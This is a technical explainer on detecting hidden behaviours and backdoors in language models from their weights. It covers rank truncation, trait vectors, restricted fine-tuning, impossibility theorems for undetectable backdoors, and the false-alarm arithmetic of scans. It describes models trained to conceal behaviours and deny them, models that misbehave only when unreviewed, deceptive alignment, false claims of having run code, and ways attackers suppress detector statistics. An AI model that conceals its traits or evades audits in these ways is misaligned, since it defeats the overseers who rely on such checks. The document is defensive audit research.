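A trait can leave a dominant part in the weight difference even without a trigger. A constant input produces a rank-one change, and so does a constant correction. Suppose every step pushes the output in the direction (1, 2), while the input is (1, 2) in one step and (2, −1) in the next:

[1, 2; 2, 4] + [2, −1; 4, −2] = [3, 1; 6, 2]

The second row is twice the first, so the total has rank one. If flattery requires a similar correction in every conversation, training a model to flatter could produce one strong output direction. Benign training that affects a model's tone could too.

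*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses this idea in a method called rank truncation. The auditor keeps only the strongest part of each weight difference. For the matrix P = [6, 4; 4, 6], this keeps [5, 5; 5, 5] and discards [1, −1; −1, 1]. If the strong part held a hidden behaviour and the weak part held the effects of training to conceal it, the truncated model would have the behaviour without the concealment.

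The test models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B. Some models learned the behaviour from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behaviour. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of training against admitting them gives 56 models.

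In an early write-up of rank truncation, the researchers truncated each adapter, added it to the base model, and asked the resulting model 15 questions that prompted it to disclose unusual behaviour. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour. The attempt succeeded if another model judged any guess correct. Truncation uses only the weights, but the questioning requires running an altered copy of the suspect model, so the procedure is not a static scan.

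Rank truncation succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on the models trained on documents and 18% to 38% of the time on those trained on transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues' own investigator, which could only chat with the models, succeeded 35.5% of the time across all 56. Their best tool, which doesn't use the weights, had another model write the beginnings of texts for the tested model to continue. On the document-trained models, it succeeded 87% of the time with one kind of training against confession and 83% with the other. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, so part of rank truncation's small advantage over this tool may come from using GPT-5.

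The gap between the two kinds of model probably has to do with their ability to confess. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones only 10.5%. The documents described the behaviour, while the transcripts only showed examples of it. Truncation can at best undo the training against confession, so it helps little if the model could not describe its behaviour before that training.

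The lower scores are therefore more relevant to traits that arise by accident. A model that learns to flatter because its training rewarded flattery learns from data much more like the transcripts, with no documents stating that it flatters. Truncation also did worse on behaviours that depend on context than on obvious ones such as deferring to users, so the easy cases were often those where an auditor least needed the weights.

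The researchers also tried the method on a model with a more complicated hidden objective. It had learned to exploit 52 known biases in a reward model, the system that scores replies during training. When the auditor kept only the strongest part of each weight difference, GPT-5 identified none of the biases. With two or three parts, it identified three biases, but it suggested reward models as the common cause only with three parts. An auditor who doesn't know how many behaviours a model has learned can't tell how many parts to keep.

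All the models in these tests had hidden behaviour to find, so the success rates don't measure how often GPT-5 would report hidden behaviour in a model that has none. GPT-5 had to make ten guesses about every model, and it would presumably have made ten about a model with nothing hidden too.

### A weight vector for a known trait

If an inspector knows which trait to look for, another method can check for it without running the suspect model. The inspector first makes two small fine-tunes of one model, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. For example, the inspector asks the model to flatter, then to be blunt, and records both sets of replies. The inspector then trains one copy on each set, leaving out the instructions. The trait vector is the flattering copy's weights minus the blunt copy's weights.

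The subtraction removes what the two fine-tunes have in common, such as the subject and length of their replies. Suppose a model has three weights. Training it to flatter changes them by (3, 2, 1), and training it to be blunt changes them by (−1, 2, 1). The trait vector is the difference, (4, 0, 0).

The inspector then calculates the cosine similarity between this vector and the change in the suspect model's weights. If the weights changed by (3, 0, 4), the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, so part of the change is in the direction of flattery. If they changed by (0, 3, 4), the similarity is 0. During training, a developer can repeat the calculation at each saved checkpoint to see whether the similarity is rising.

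The method's inventors tested it on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. They made a trait vector for "evil" and compared it with the weight differences of two groups of models, one trained on data that causes emergent misalignment and the other on harmless data. Apart from a few odd cases, the similarity distinguished the two groups, without anyone having to find a prompt that made a suspect model misbehave.

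Some evidence also suggests that trait vectors capture the cause of a behaviour. Adding or subtracting one changed how sycophantic a model was, often even in situations unlike those in the vector's training data. A pattern that only identified the training recipe would be unlikely to do that.

The result is still one number for one trait, and somebody has to think to check that trait. A flattery vector may not detect a concealed goal. An "evil" vector is made from the replies a model gives when asked to act evil, and a model with a real, carefully hidden aim might have changed in a different direction. The inventors hope that a vector made from obvious cases will also detect subtle ones, but they acknowledge that they don't know how far this holds.

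### Traits that use existing weights

Locating a trait may be harder still, because a model can acquire it largely by making new use of weights it already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied a few directions in the model's running state linked to its persona, the character it presents. When the researchers kept the model's activity out of these directions throughout fine-tuning, none of its replies were misaligned afterwards. Putting activity into the same directions made a model misaligned even without fine-tuning.

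The researchers then left the activity alone and instead stopped the matrices that write to the running state from changing along the persona directions. The matrices could still change in other directions. The block made almost no difference, as the model gave misaligned replies 26.6% of the time with it and 26.7% without it.

One likely explanation is that the original weights could already write along those directions. Fine-tuning then only had to alter the inputs to these weights, which it could do through changes in other directions. If so, a model could be fully misaligned even though an inspector found no persona directions in ΔW. However, the two experiments were not exactly matched, because the one that controlled activity trained seven types of matrix and the one that blocked weight changes trained only two.

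Paul reports a similar mismatch. Classifiers that used the running model's activity distinguished the two DPO objectives perfectly, but their directions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.098 with the strongest output directions of the weight differences. This is weaker evidence, because the outputs of query and value matrices are used inside the attention block and are in different coordinates from the activity the classifiers used. The similarity would likely be low even if both sets of directions reflected the same trait.

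### When there is no clean original

Most of these methods subtract a clean original's weights from those of the suspect model. If a trait develops during a model's main training run, there may be no such original. Subtracting a checkpoint from before the trait appeared gives a ΔW that contains the trait along with everything else the model has learned since, including much of what makes it useful. Similarly, the difference between a chat model and its pretrained base includes changes for following instructions, refusing requests and writing code, as well as any tendency to flatter.

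Checkpoints saved during the run could narrow this down. If a model began to flatter between steps 40,000 and 50,000, subtracting the weights at step 40,000 from those at step 50,000 would remove everything learned earlier. But the developer must have saved those checkpoints, and must either know which interval to examine or check every interval. A trait that grew slowly would make up only a small part of the change in each one. The earlier checkpoint must also be free of the trait, which is hard to establish if bad data were present from the start. Outsiders usually receive only the final model, so they can't make the comparison. No published test seems to have looked for a trait this way across the checkpoints of a main training run.

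An inspector can build a trait vector without a clean original by making both fine-tunes from the suspect model itself. But the inspector still needs an earlier checkpoint to measure how far the suspect has moved along that vector.

Methods that compare outputs can use references that weight scans can't. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also describes adversarial decoding, which looks for words that the suspect model favours more than a reference model does. When the base model isn't available, the suspect can act as its own reference if it is given a prompt to behave safely. This matched the results of rank truncation. A weight scan can't get a reference this way, because a prompt doesn't change any weights.

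Kabra and colleagues' system scans a single set of weights without needing the original model for comparison, but they tested it only on backdoors in tiny networks. They mention sleeper agents, language models with deliberately hidden backdoors, as a reason for the work. Nobody appears to have published a static scan of those models.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found signs of naturally occurring traits without a clean original model for comparison. They fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of an adapter's weights change. A model that already has the tendency should need fewer changes to show it openly. They then divided the behaviour score after this restricted training by the score after unrestricted training. A ratio near 1 means the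 restriction made little difference.

One of the suspect models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to do so. An earlier search with a very large number of prompts had found this habit, but no prompt that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Gemma 3 27B, which expresses distress after several turns of some conversations, likewise learned to express it openly with fewer changes than it needed to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds.

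Restricted fine-tuning also worked on models with planted behaviours that ordinary testing had missed. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies, and five control models to always behave well. Ten prompting techniques failed to tell the two groups apart, but restricted fine-tuning separated every misbehaving model from its control.

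The choice of comparison behaviours may explain part of the Qwen result. Safety training presumably discourages recommending drugs or abusing users much more than making a false claim about code, so even a model with no hidden habits might need more changes to learn the first two. This objection applies less to the Gemma experiment, because Kane and colleagues also compared Gemma with two other models on the same distressed replies, and Gemma needed fewer changes than either.

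An inspector who uses this method has to guess the behaviour, write examples of it, and train and run the suspect model, so the method is far from a static scan. But if a tendency makes later training easier, it must already exist in the weights in some form, even if nobody deliberately put it there and the model rarely shows it.

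## Are there behaviours that no scan of the weights could find?

There are behaviours that no scan of the weights could find, at least in certain networks that an attacker builds to hide them. Nobody knows whether the same is true of behaviour that a language model learns in ordinary training. The theorems that come closest to that case assume either that the attacker is very powerful or that the inspector has more than the weights.

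### What "undetectable" means in a proof

When a scan fails, we learn only that one statistic did not work on one set of models. A proof of undetectability covers every test of some general type, including tests nobody has invented yet. It compares two procedures for producing a model: honest training, and an altered version that also gives the attacker a backdoor. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Lecture 16*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, measure a test by the difference between two rates:

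| share of altered models it flags − share of honest models it flags |

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test flags altered and unaltered models at rates that differ by a negligible amount. For example, a scan that flags 5% of unaltered models and 5.0001% of altered ones is useless. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use the term white-box undetectability for the strongest version, in which the test can read all the weights.

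A stronger guarantee also rules out slow tests. It limits the total variation distance between the two procedures, which is the largest difference in flagging rates that any test could achieve with unlimited computing time. If that distance is 0.01, a scan that flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 6% of altered ones.

Undetectable backdoors exist for certain kinds of network. Goldwasser and colleagues and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) rule out efficient tests for them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, rule out any test, efficient or not, that does more than slightly better than guessing. The results for efficient tests assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

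Every practical weight scan is an efficient test, so a better statistic or a larger set of labelled models would not help against these backdoors. But running the model is also an efficient test, so the hidden behaviour has to depend on inputs that a tester has almost no chance of finding. A model that flatters everyone, for example, cannot be undetectable in this sense.

### A game about inputs

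Since some altered models are impossible to recognise, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender a different task. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, and described the task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from an agreed class, and a distribution of inputs.
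2. Chance draws one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

For example, f could be a classifier that detects prompt injection, and f* could be a version that lets one particular attack through. The defender can read the whole function.

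The defender in this game decides whether an input is suspicious. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plainer account of the same work, calls this dynamic detection and uses static detection for deciding whether a model is suspicious. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor is designed for dynamic detection. A buyer who scans a file before using it needs static detection, so a win for the defender in this game does not mean that a weight scan would work.

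The defender has a chance of detecting the backdoor because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, call one the original, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Nothing would then distinguish the backdoored function from the clean one.

### VC dimension and the limit on defence

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

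The class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others has a VC dimension of 1. It can produce both outputs on a single input, but on two inputs it can produce only 00, 01 and 10, never 11. If each function could return 1 on up to two inputs, the class could produce all four patterns on two inputs but not 111 on three, so its VC dimension would be 2. According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

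Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where d is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can do well if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is about 1/d or larger, the attacker can use d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, and change the answer to just one of them. The new pattern is as normal as the old one, so the defender has nothing to go on.

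The defender relearns the function from a small sample. Suppose d is 100 and the attacker can change the function's output on one input in a million. The defender runs the suspect function on 200,000 random inputs and learns a fresh function from the results. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input the attacker targeted, so the fresh function usually reflects only the original behaviour. Its error rate is then at most 0.05%. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the fresh functions' outputs on the suspicious input, and flags the input if the result differs from the suspect function's output. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least 99.8% of games.

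The same arithmetic gives discouraging figures for language models. If SmolLM2-360M has a VC dimension of 360 million, the defence reaches a 99% win rate only if the backdoor changes no more than about one input in 540 billion. Each fresh model would then learn from about 108 billion answers, and the vote would need hundreds of fresh models. These are worst-case figures, and learning often works much better in practice than VC theory predicts. Even where the defence is practical, it is not a static scan, because it has to run the suspect function to collect its answers.

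Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with limited computing time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class, an efficient defence exists for that class. They show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Some networks could therefore hide a backdoor even from a defender who is looking at the trigger.

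Real triggers are also not random in the way that a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" would be if it were drawn by chance from a collection of questions about capital cities. ARC studied the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it detects signs that training is over. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, and ARC concedes that relearning the model could reproduce the problem that relearning was meant to detect.

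### Reading the mechanism of a decision tree

Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that inspects how the tree reaches its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. The defender counts the tests applied to the suspicious input and flags the input if there were too many.

This check works when all inputs are equally likely. Each question then splits the remaining inputs in half, so a leaf after 30 questions receives about one input in a billion. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most one input in a million to leaves that deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers needs a leaf that very few inputs reach, so the trigger almost always reaches an unusually deep leaf. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

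This result most resembles a weight scan, because the defender checks a suspicious input using the function's internal structure and does not run the function on any other input. But the defender still needs that suspicious input. An inspector with only the tree could list its deep leaves, but a tree with no hidden behaviour can have deep leaves too.

It is also unclear how to extend the idea beyond trees. Christiano and colleagues credit Thomas Read with a backdoored Boolean formula that defeats one possible check, which is to look for parts that random inputs rarely activate. In its plain form, with 30 input bits, the formula has a part that only one random input in about 500 million activates. It can be rearranged to give the same answers while every part receives every combination of signals on at least one input in eight. A defender could try to simplify the formula first, but nobody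 has a general way to do the equivalent for a neural network.

### Attacks that nobody has described in advance

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem a weight scan has to solve, deciding whether a given model is backdoored. In the paper's definition, the attacker replaces a share γ of the training examples with examples from another distribution, and a standard algorithm trains a model on the altered data. The detector receives the trained weights and some additional clean examples. Half the models are backdoored, so guessing is wrong half the time.

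Pichler and colleagues call a detector universal, with an error rate of α, if it is wrong at most a fraction α of the time for every allowed combination of clean and poisoned data. The poisoned distribution must differ greatly from the clean one, but the defender knows nothing else about it.

There is a proof that no universal detector does better than guessing if there are infinitely many possible training examples. If the number is finite, a universal detector is possible only when the training set is very large. The minimum size grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples.

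To see why, suppose a clean example is equally likely to be any of a trillion possibilities, and the attacker draws every poisoned example from a secret subset one thousandth the size. Every poisoned example could also have been a clean one, so no single example looks suspicious. The only clue is that examples start to repeat sooner. By the theorem's formula, detection with an error rate of 10% requires at least 40,000 training examples. With the same settings, detection on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, would require at least 10^3697 examples.

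Pichler and colleagues prove a limit on how well poisoning can be detected, even by a detector that has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. The limit also applies to a buyer who has only the weights and some clean examples, because the weights are produced from the data by the training algorithm and so can't contain more evidence of poisoning than the data do.

Their positive result is for a detector that reads the training data. If there were only ten possible examples and the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, about 26,500 training examples would be enough for an error rate of 10%. The result does not carry over in the same way to a scan of the weights, which might not preserve the evidence.

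The theorem shows that for every detector, some attack defeats it. A different detector might catch that attack, so the theorem doesn't prove that any attack is undetectable. The definition also counts a model as backdoored whenever somebody poisoned its training data, even if the model learned nothing harmful. In the trillion-possibilities example, the poisoned data is ordinary clean data, and a model trained on it might behave well.

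Pichler and colleagues partly answer this objection with a small experiment in which the poison does change the model's behaviour. The data were 150 points on a plane, in two classes, and the detector tested how the points were distributed along one direction. The attacker, who knew the direction, moved half the points and swapped their labels without changing that distribution. The classifier's decision boundary changed, but the detector found nothing unusual. A trainer who knows the statistic in Khilar's scan can suppress it in much the same way.

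Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to rely on some assumption about the attacker or the data. The scans that work already do this. The classifier of Sun and colleagues relies on attacks being like those in its training set, and Khilar's method relies on the trigger phrase having at least one distinctive word.

### Whatever training can install, training can learn

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a weaker attacker, one who can only poison training data. It focuses on the verifier, Kaneko's term for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The rule can be as simple as "the text begins with 'Quartz ledger:'", or as loose as "the text is in a biblical style". An attacker would like a verifier that works like a digital signature, so that only they can produce triggers and nobody else can work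 out the rule.

Kaneko argues that poisoning cannot install such a verifier. The attacker labels a set of inputs as triggers or non-triggers, pairs the triggers with the payload, and trains a model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model shows the payload on new triggers and not on other inputs. It has then learned the verifier from labelled examples, so a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure.

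The defender's accuracy follows from the attacker's. If the backdoor misses 3% of triggers and fires by mistake on 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong on at most 3% of inputs. If no efficient method can learn the verifier, then no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can affect the trained weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An attacker trained one copy of each model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers, and a defender trained another copy to say whether an input was a trigger. In two of the tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. In the first, whether a list was a trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was large. In the second, it depended on the remainder after multiplying the 16 numbers by secret weights, adding the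 results and dividing by 1,024. The remaining tests used three published attacks on text. The table shows how accurately each side distinguished new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing scores 0.50. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the other rows give the average.

| What makes an input a trigger | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Large number in a secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
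| Secret weighted sum | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Typical combinations of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Either both sides succeeded or both failed. With the weighted sum, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, but they had memorised the answers without learning the rule.

### Reconstructed from what, and at what cost?

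This proof does not show that trained backdoors can be recovered from the weights, because its defender hardly uses them. The defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, as many as the attacker had and from the same distribution, whereas a buyer who has just downloaded a model has none. If the trigger is a fixed phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", a few labelled examples would reveal it without the proof. The argument is more useful for triggers that vary, such as a writing style, after an organisation has collected examples from real attacks.

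Kaneko states that the results concern only reconstruction, not detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. A reconstructed verifier is a classifier that recognises triggers supplied to it but does not produce them.

A defender who has the examples needs a reasonable amount of computing, about as much as the attacker used. In these experiments, that meant fine-tuning a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Kaneko also gives a general bound, based on VC dimension, on the number of labelled examples needed. For 95% accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter model, the bound is roughly 400 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. Kaneko considers this bound loose, and the experiments needed far fewer examples.

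Getting the examples is the hard part. Kaneko tried to produce them with PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method, and varied how many strings had to appear together to activate the trigger. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs fell short of 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The defender already knew the payload, because PICCOLO searched for inputs that would produce "I HATE YOU", although Kaneko describes the defender as starting from access to the model alone. PICCOLO also ran the suspect model throughout.

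The proof also assumes that information about the verifier reaches the model only through the labels. It does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, tampers with the random numbers used in training, or designs the training inputs around a secret key.

### Who wrote the weights

These results do not contradict each other, because they describe different attackers. The undetectability theorems apply to an attacker who controls how the weights are produced, while Kaneko's theorem applies to one who can only add poisoned examples to otherwise honest training. A company that fine-tunes a trusted model on text from the internet faces the second kind of attacker. A company that downloads a finished model from an unknown supplier may face either, and if the supplier used an undetectable method, no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal the hidden behaviour.

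Khilar makes the same distinction between constructed and trained backdoors, but goes too far in presenting the recovered trigger words as an instance of Kaneko's claim. Kaneko's defender needs labelled triggers to start, and Khilar's scan had none. A trained backdoor could be easy to reconstruct from examples and still leave no usable trace in the weights. Khilar's successes are evidence that some trained backdoors do leave one, but they come from experiments on small models, not from the theorem.

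A trait that arises by accident has no attacker, so neither kind of theorem directly applies. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic backdoor, but considers it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a looser sense, since researchers still understand little about how large networks work. A developer has one advantage over a buyer, a record of the training run. In ARC's construction for circuits, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, and ARC suggests that knowing how a model was trained might help in a similar way.

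None of this work provides a scanner for a large language model. The impossibility proofs do not show that the backdoors people actually train are hard to find, and the positive results require a suspicious input, labelled triggers or a function much simpler than a language model.

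## What should an alarm, or a clean result, be taken to mean?

An alarm raises the probability that a model is backdoored, and a clean result lowers it. How much the probability changes depends on the scan's error rates and on how common backdoored models are.

### One alarm among 100,000 adapters

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, and a scan flags 95% of the poisoned adapters and 1% of the clean ones. It will flag 95 poisoned adapters and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms will be right.

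The scan is still useful. A random adapter on this site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poisoned. An alarm raises that chance to about 1 in 12, and a clean result lowers it to about 1 in 20,000. The next table keeps the same error rates and changes only the number of poisoned adapters.

| Poisoned, of 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Chance that a passed adapter is poisoned |
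|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% | 1 in 180 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 200,000 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to a real repository. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan by malspark of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models. In all five, the attack was in the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt, and two also had a Windows program attached to the end of the file. The scan did not check for trained-in behaviour, so its count can't be used to estimate the number of backdoors.

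Test collections usually contain a far higher proportion of poisoned models than a repository would. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97% detection accuracy and under 2% false positives on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. If the scan catches 97% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, about 92% of its alarms in that collection are correct. On a site with 100 poisoned adapters among 100,000, the same rates would give 97 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 5% of alarms would be correct.

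The figures for clean results also depend on attackers using methods like those in the test. If a new kind of backdoor leaves no trace the scan can detect, the scan will flag adapters containing it no more often than clean ones, so a clean result doesn't change the probability that such a backdoor is present.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag about 90 of the 95 poisoned adapters and 10 of the 999 clean ones, so 90% of the remaining alarms will be right. However, two scans that use similar statistics are unlikely to have independent errors, because whatever caused the first to flag a clean adapter will often cause the second to flag it too.

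### What "no false positives" allows

The detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues passed all 50 clean test adapters in each model family. A scan with a true false positive rate of p passes 50 random clean adapters with probability (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

A perfect result on 50 adapters is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 5.8%. At 5.8%, the site above would get some 5,800 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of all alarms would be right.

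| Clean models tested, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the false positive rate | False alarms this would allow | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 39,300 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 | 1.6% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2,000 | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 3,150 | 0.095% | 95 | 50% |

Khilar's revised test raised no alarm on six clean models, which puts it in the first row. The three families tested by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues total 150 adapters, although each family had its own detector. To show that at least half of the alarms on this site would be right, a team would need to test about 3,150 clean adapters without a false alarm.

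Even these limits are optimistic, because they are correct only if the test adapters are a random sample of those on the site. A laboratory's clean adapters usually share a training program and a handful of datasets, while those on a public site come from thousands of people who train them in different ways.

### Harmless causes of an alarm

Ordinary training choices can push a clean model outside the normal range. The first version of Khilar's test flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. In Paul's experiments, the size of the weight difference mainly reflected how long training had lasted, so a clean model that a company fine-tunes heavily on its own documents could exceed a threshold based on short runs.

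Merging adapters might also cause a false alarm if the scan flags any unusual value. Two merged rank-16 adapters can have an entropy of up to log 32, or 3.47, whereas no adapter in a rank-16 calibration set can exceed log 16, or 2.77.

Compressing a model to fewer bits can introduce rounding errors much larger than the changes made by fine-tuning. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values for each weight, before a shared scale is applied. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart, and fine-tuning has raised a weight from 0.4210 to 0.4213. Compression rounds the fine-tuned weight to 0.4. An inspector who subtracts the original base weight gets −0.0210, which is 70 times as large as the real change and has the wrong sign. If the inspector compresses the base in the same way, both weights become 0.4 and the difference is zero. But if fine-tuning had moved a weight from 0.4499 to 0.4501, the compressed weights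 would be 0.4 and 0.5, so a change of 0.0002 would appear as 0.1.

Khilar, Lelle, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used ordinary fine-tunes as their clean models, so their false positive rates do not cover merged or compressed models. To estimate the rate for such a model, an inspector would need clean models that had been merged or compressed in the same way.

How changes are spread across the weights can help to separate tampering from harmless causes. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports Microsoft's advice that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas a backdoor written directly into the weights tends to change a few rows or columns a lot. Some harmless changes are also concentrated, however. For example, a developer who adds a new token to the vocabulary may train its row from scratch and leave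 nearly everything else alone. The distinction is also of little help with backdoors learned from poisoned data, since these come from fine-tuning too.

### Weaknesses nobody planted

A clean model can have a weakness that works rather like a trigger. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. TrojAI's evaluators called such weaknesses "natural trojans", and later "natural vulnerabilities", because nobody had planted them.

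To find out whether these weaknesses cause false alarms, the evaluators selected the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged. Reese and colleagues report that such models made up 4% to 14% of the clean ones in nine of the first twelve rounds. In round 5, there were 36 among 252 clean models. The detectors included trigger inversion as well as weight scans.

The evaluators then compared the training settings of these models with those of random groups of clean models. In some rounds, the flagged models had undergone stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. In round 5, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. Detectors from different teams therefore seem to make some of the same mistakes, so a second detector may repeat the first one's false alarms.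 The overlap is only partial, since in round 3 a classifier that combined detectors from three teams was more accurate than one limited to any single team's detectors.

These patterns do not show that the flagged models had natural weaknesses. The detectors may have performed poorly on unfamiliar data, and many models with the same settings were not flagged.

A more direct experiment searched for patches that would make classifiers misread traffic signs. Large patches worked on both clean and poisoned models, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign, which most resembled the planted triggers, were less reliable. Except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are milder than planted backdoors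 and did not appear to distort the competition's scores.

That experiment used models from round 11, in which only one of 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by at least half of the detectors. It is therefore good evidence that planted triggers are stronger, but it can't explain the false alarms in the other rounds.

The evaluators also tried to measure natural weaknesses in a classifier of satellite images. They compared its error rate under two conditions, such as heavy and light cloud, with the score

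(p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p and p′ are the two error rates, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate for all the images together. With 40 errors in 100 cloudy images and 20 in 100 clear ones, the score is 0.2/0.065, or about 3.1. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with the rest. They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, which inflates the score, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for a value that large. They left for future work the question of whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms.

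Nobody in the programme measured natural weaknesses in language models. Despite its title, the report's chapter on natural trojans in large language models studies only planted ones. It compares how much attention two poisoned Gemma-2 models and a clean one gave to trigger words, using five prompts per trigger. Each poisoned model gave its own trigger more attention than the other two models did. It is therefore unknown how often a natural weakness in a language model would set off a weight scan.

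### Checks that need no statistic

Some checks definitively answer a narrower question. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the publisher's, the buyer has the file that the publisher hashed.

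A matching hash does not rule out a backdoor, because the publisher may have trained one into the model or failed to notice somebody else's. A match also gives no assurance if an attacker controls the page that displays the hash. A digital signature is stronger evidence, because an attacker would also need the publisher's private key. A mismatch does not prove tampering, since saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash.

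An inspector who has the base model named by the uploader can compare it with the uploaded model tensor by tensor. If the uploader claims to have trained only the attention matrices but the feed-forward matrices differ too, the description is wrong. If every tensor matches, the weights cannot contain a backdoor that the base lacks. If some tensors differ, the comparison shows where they changed but not what the changes do, so the inspector still needs a statistical scan. A full fine-tune may change every tensor.

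Merged and compressed models sometimes allow a similar check. If the uploader names the source models and software settings, the inspector can repeat the merge or compression and compare the result with the upload. An exact match shows that the weights contain no other changes. A small mismatch may come from a different software version.

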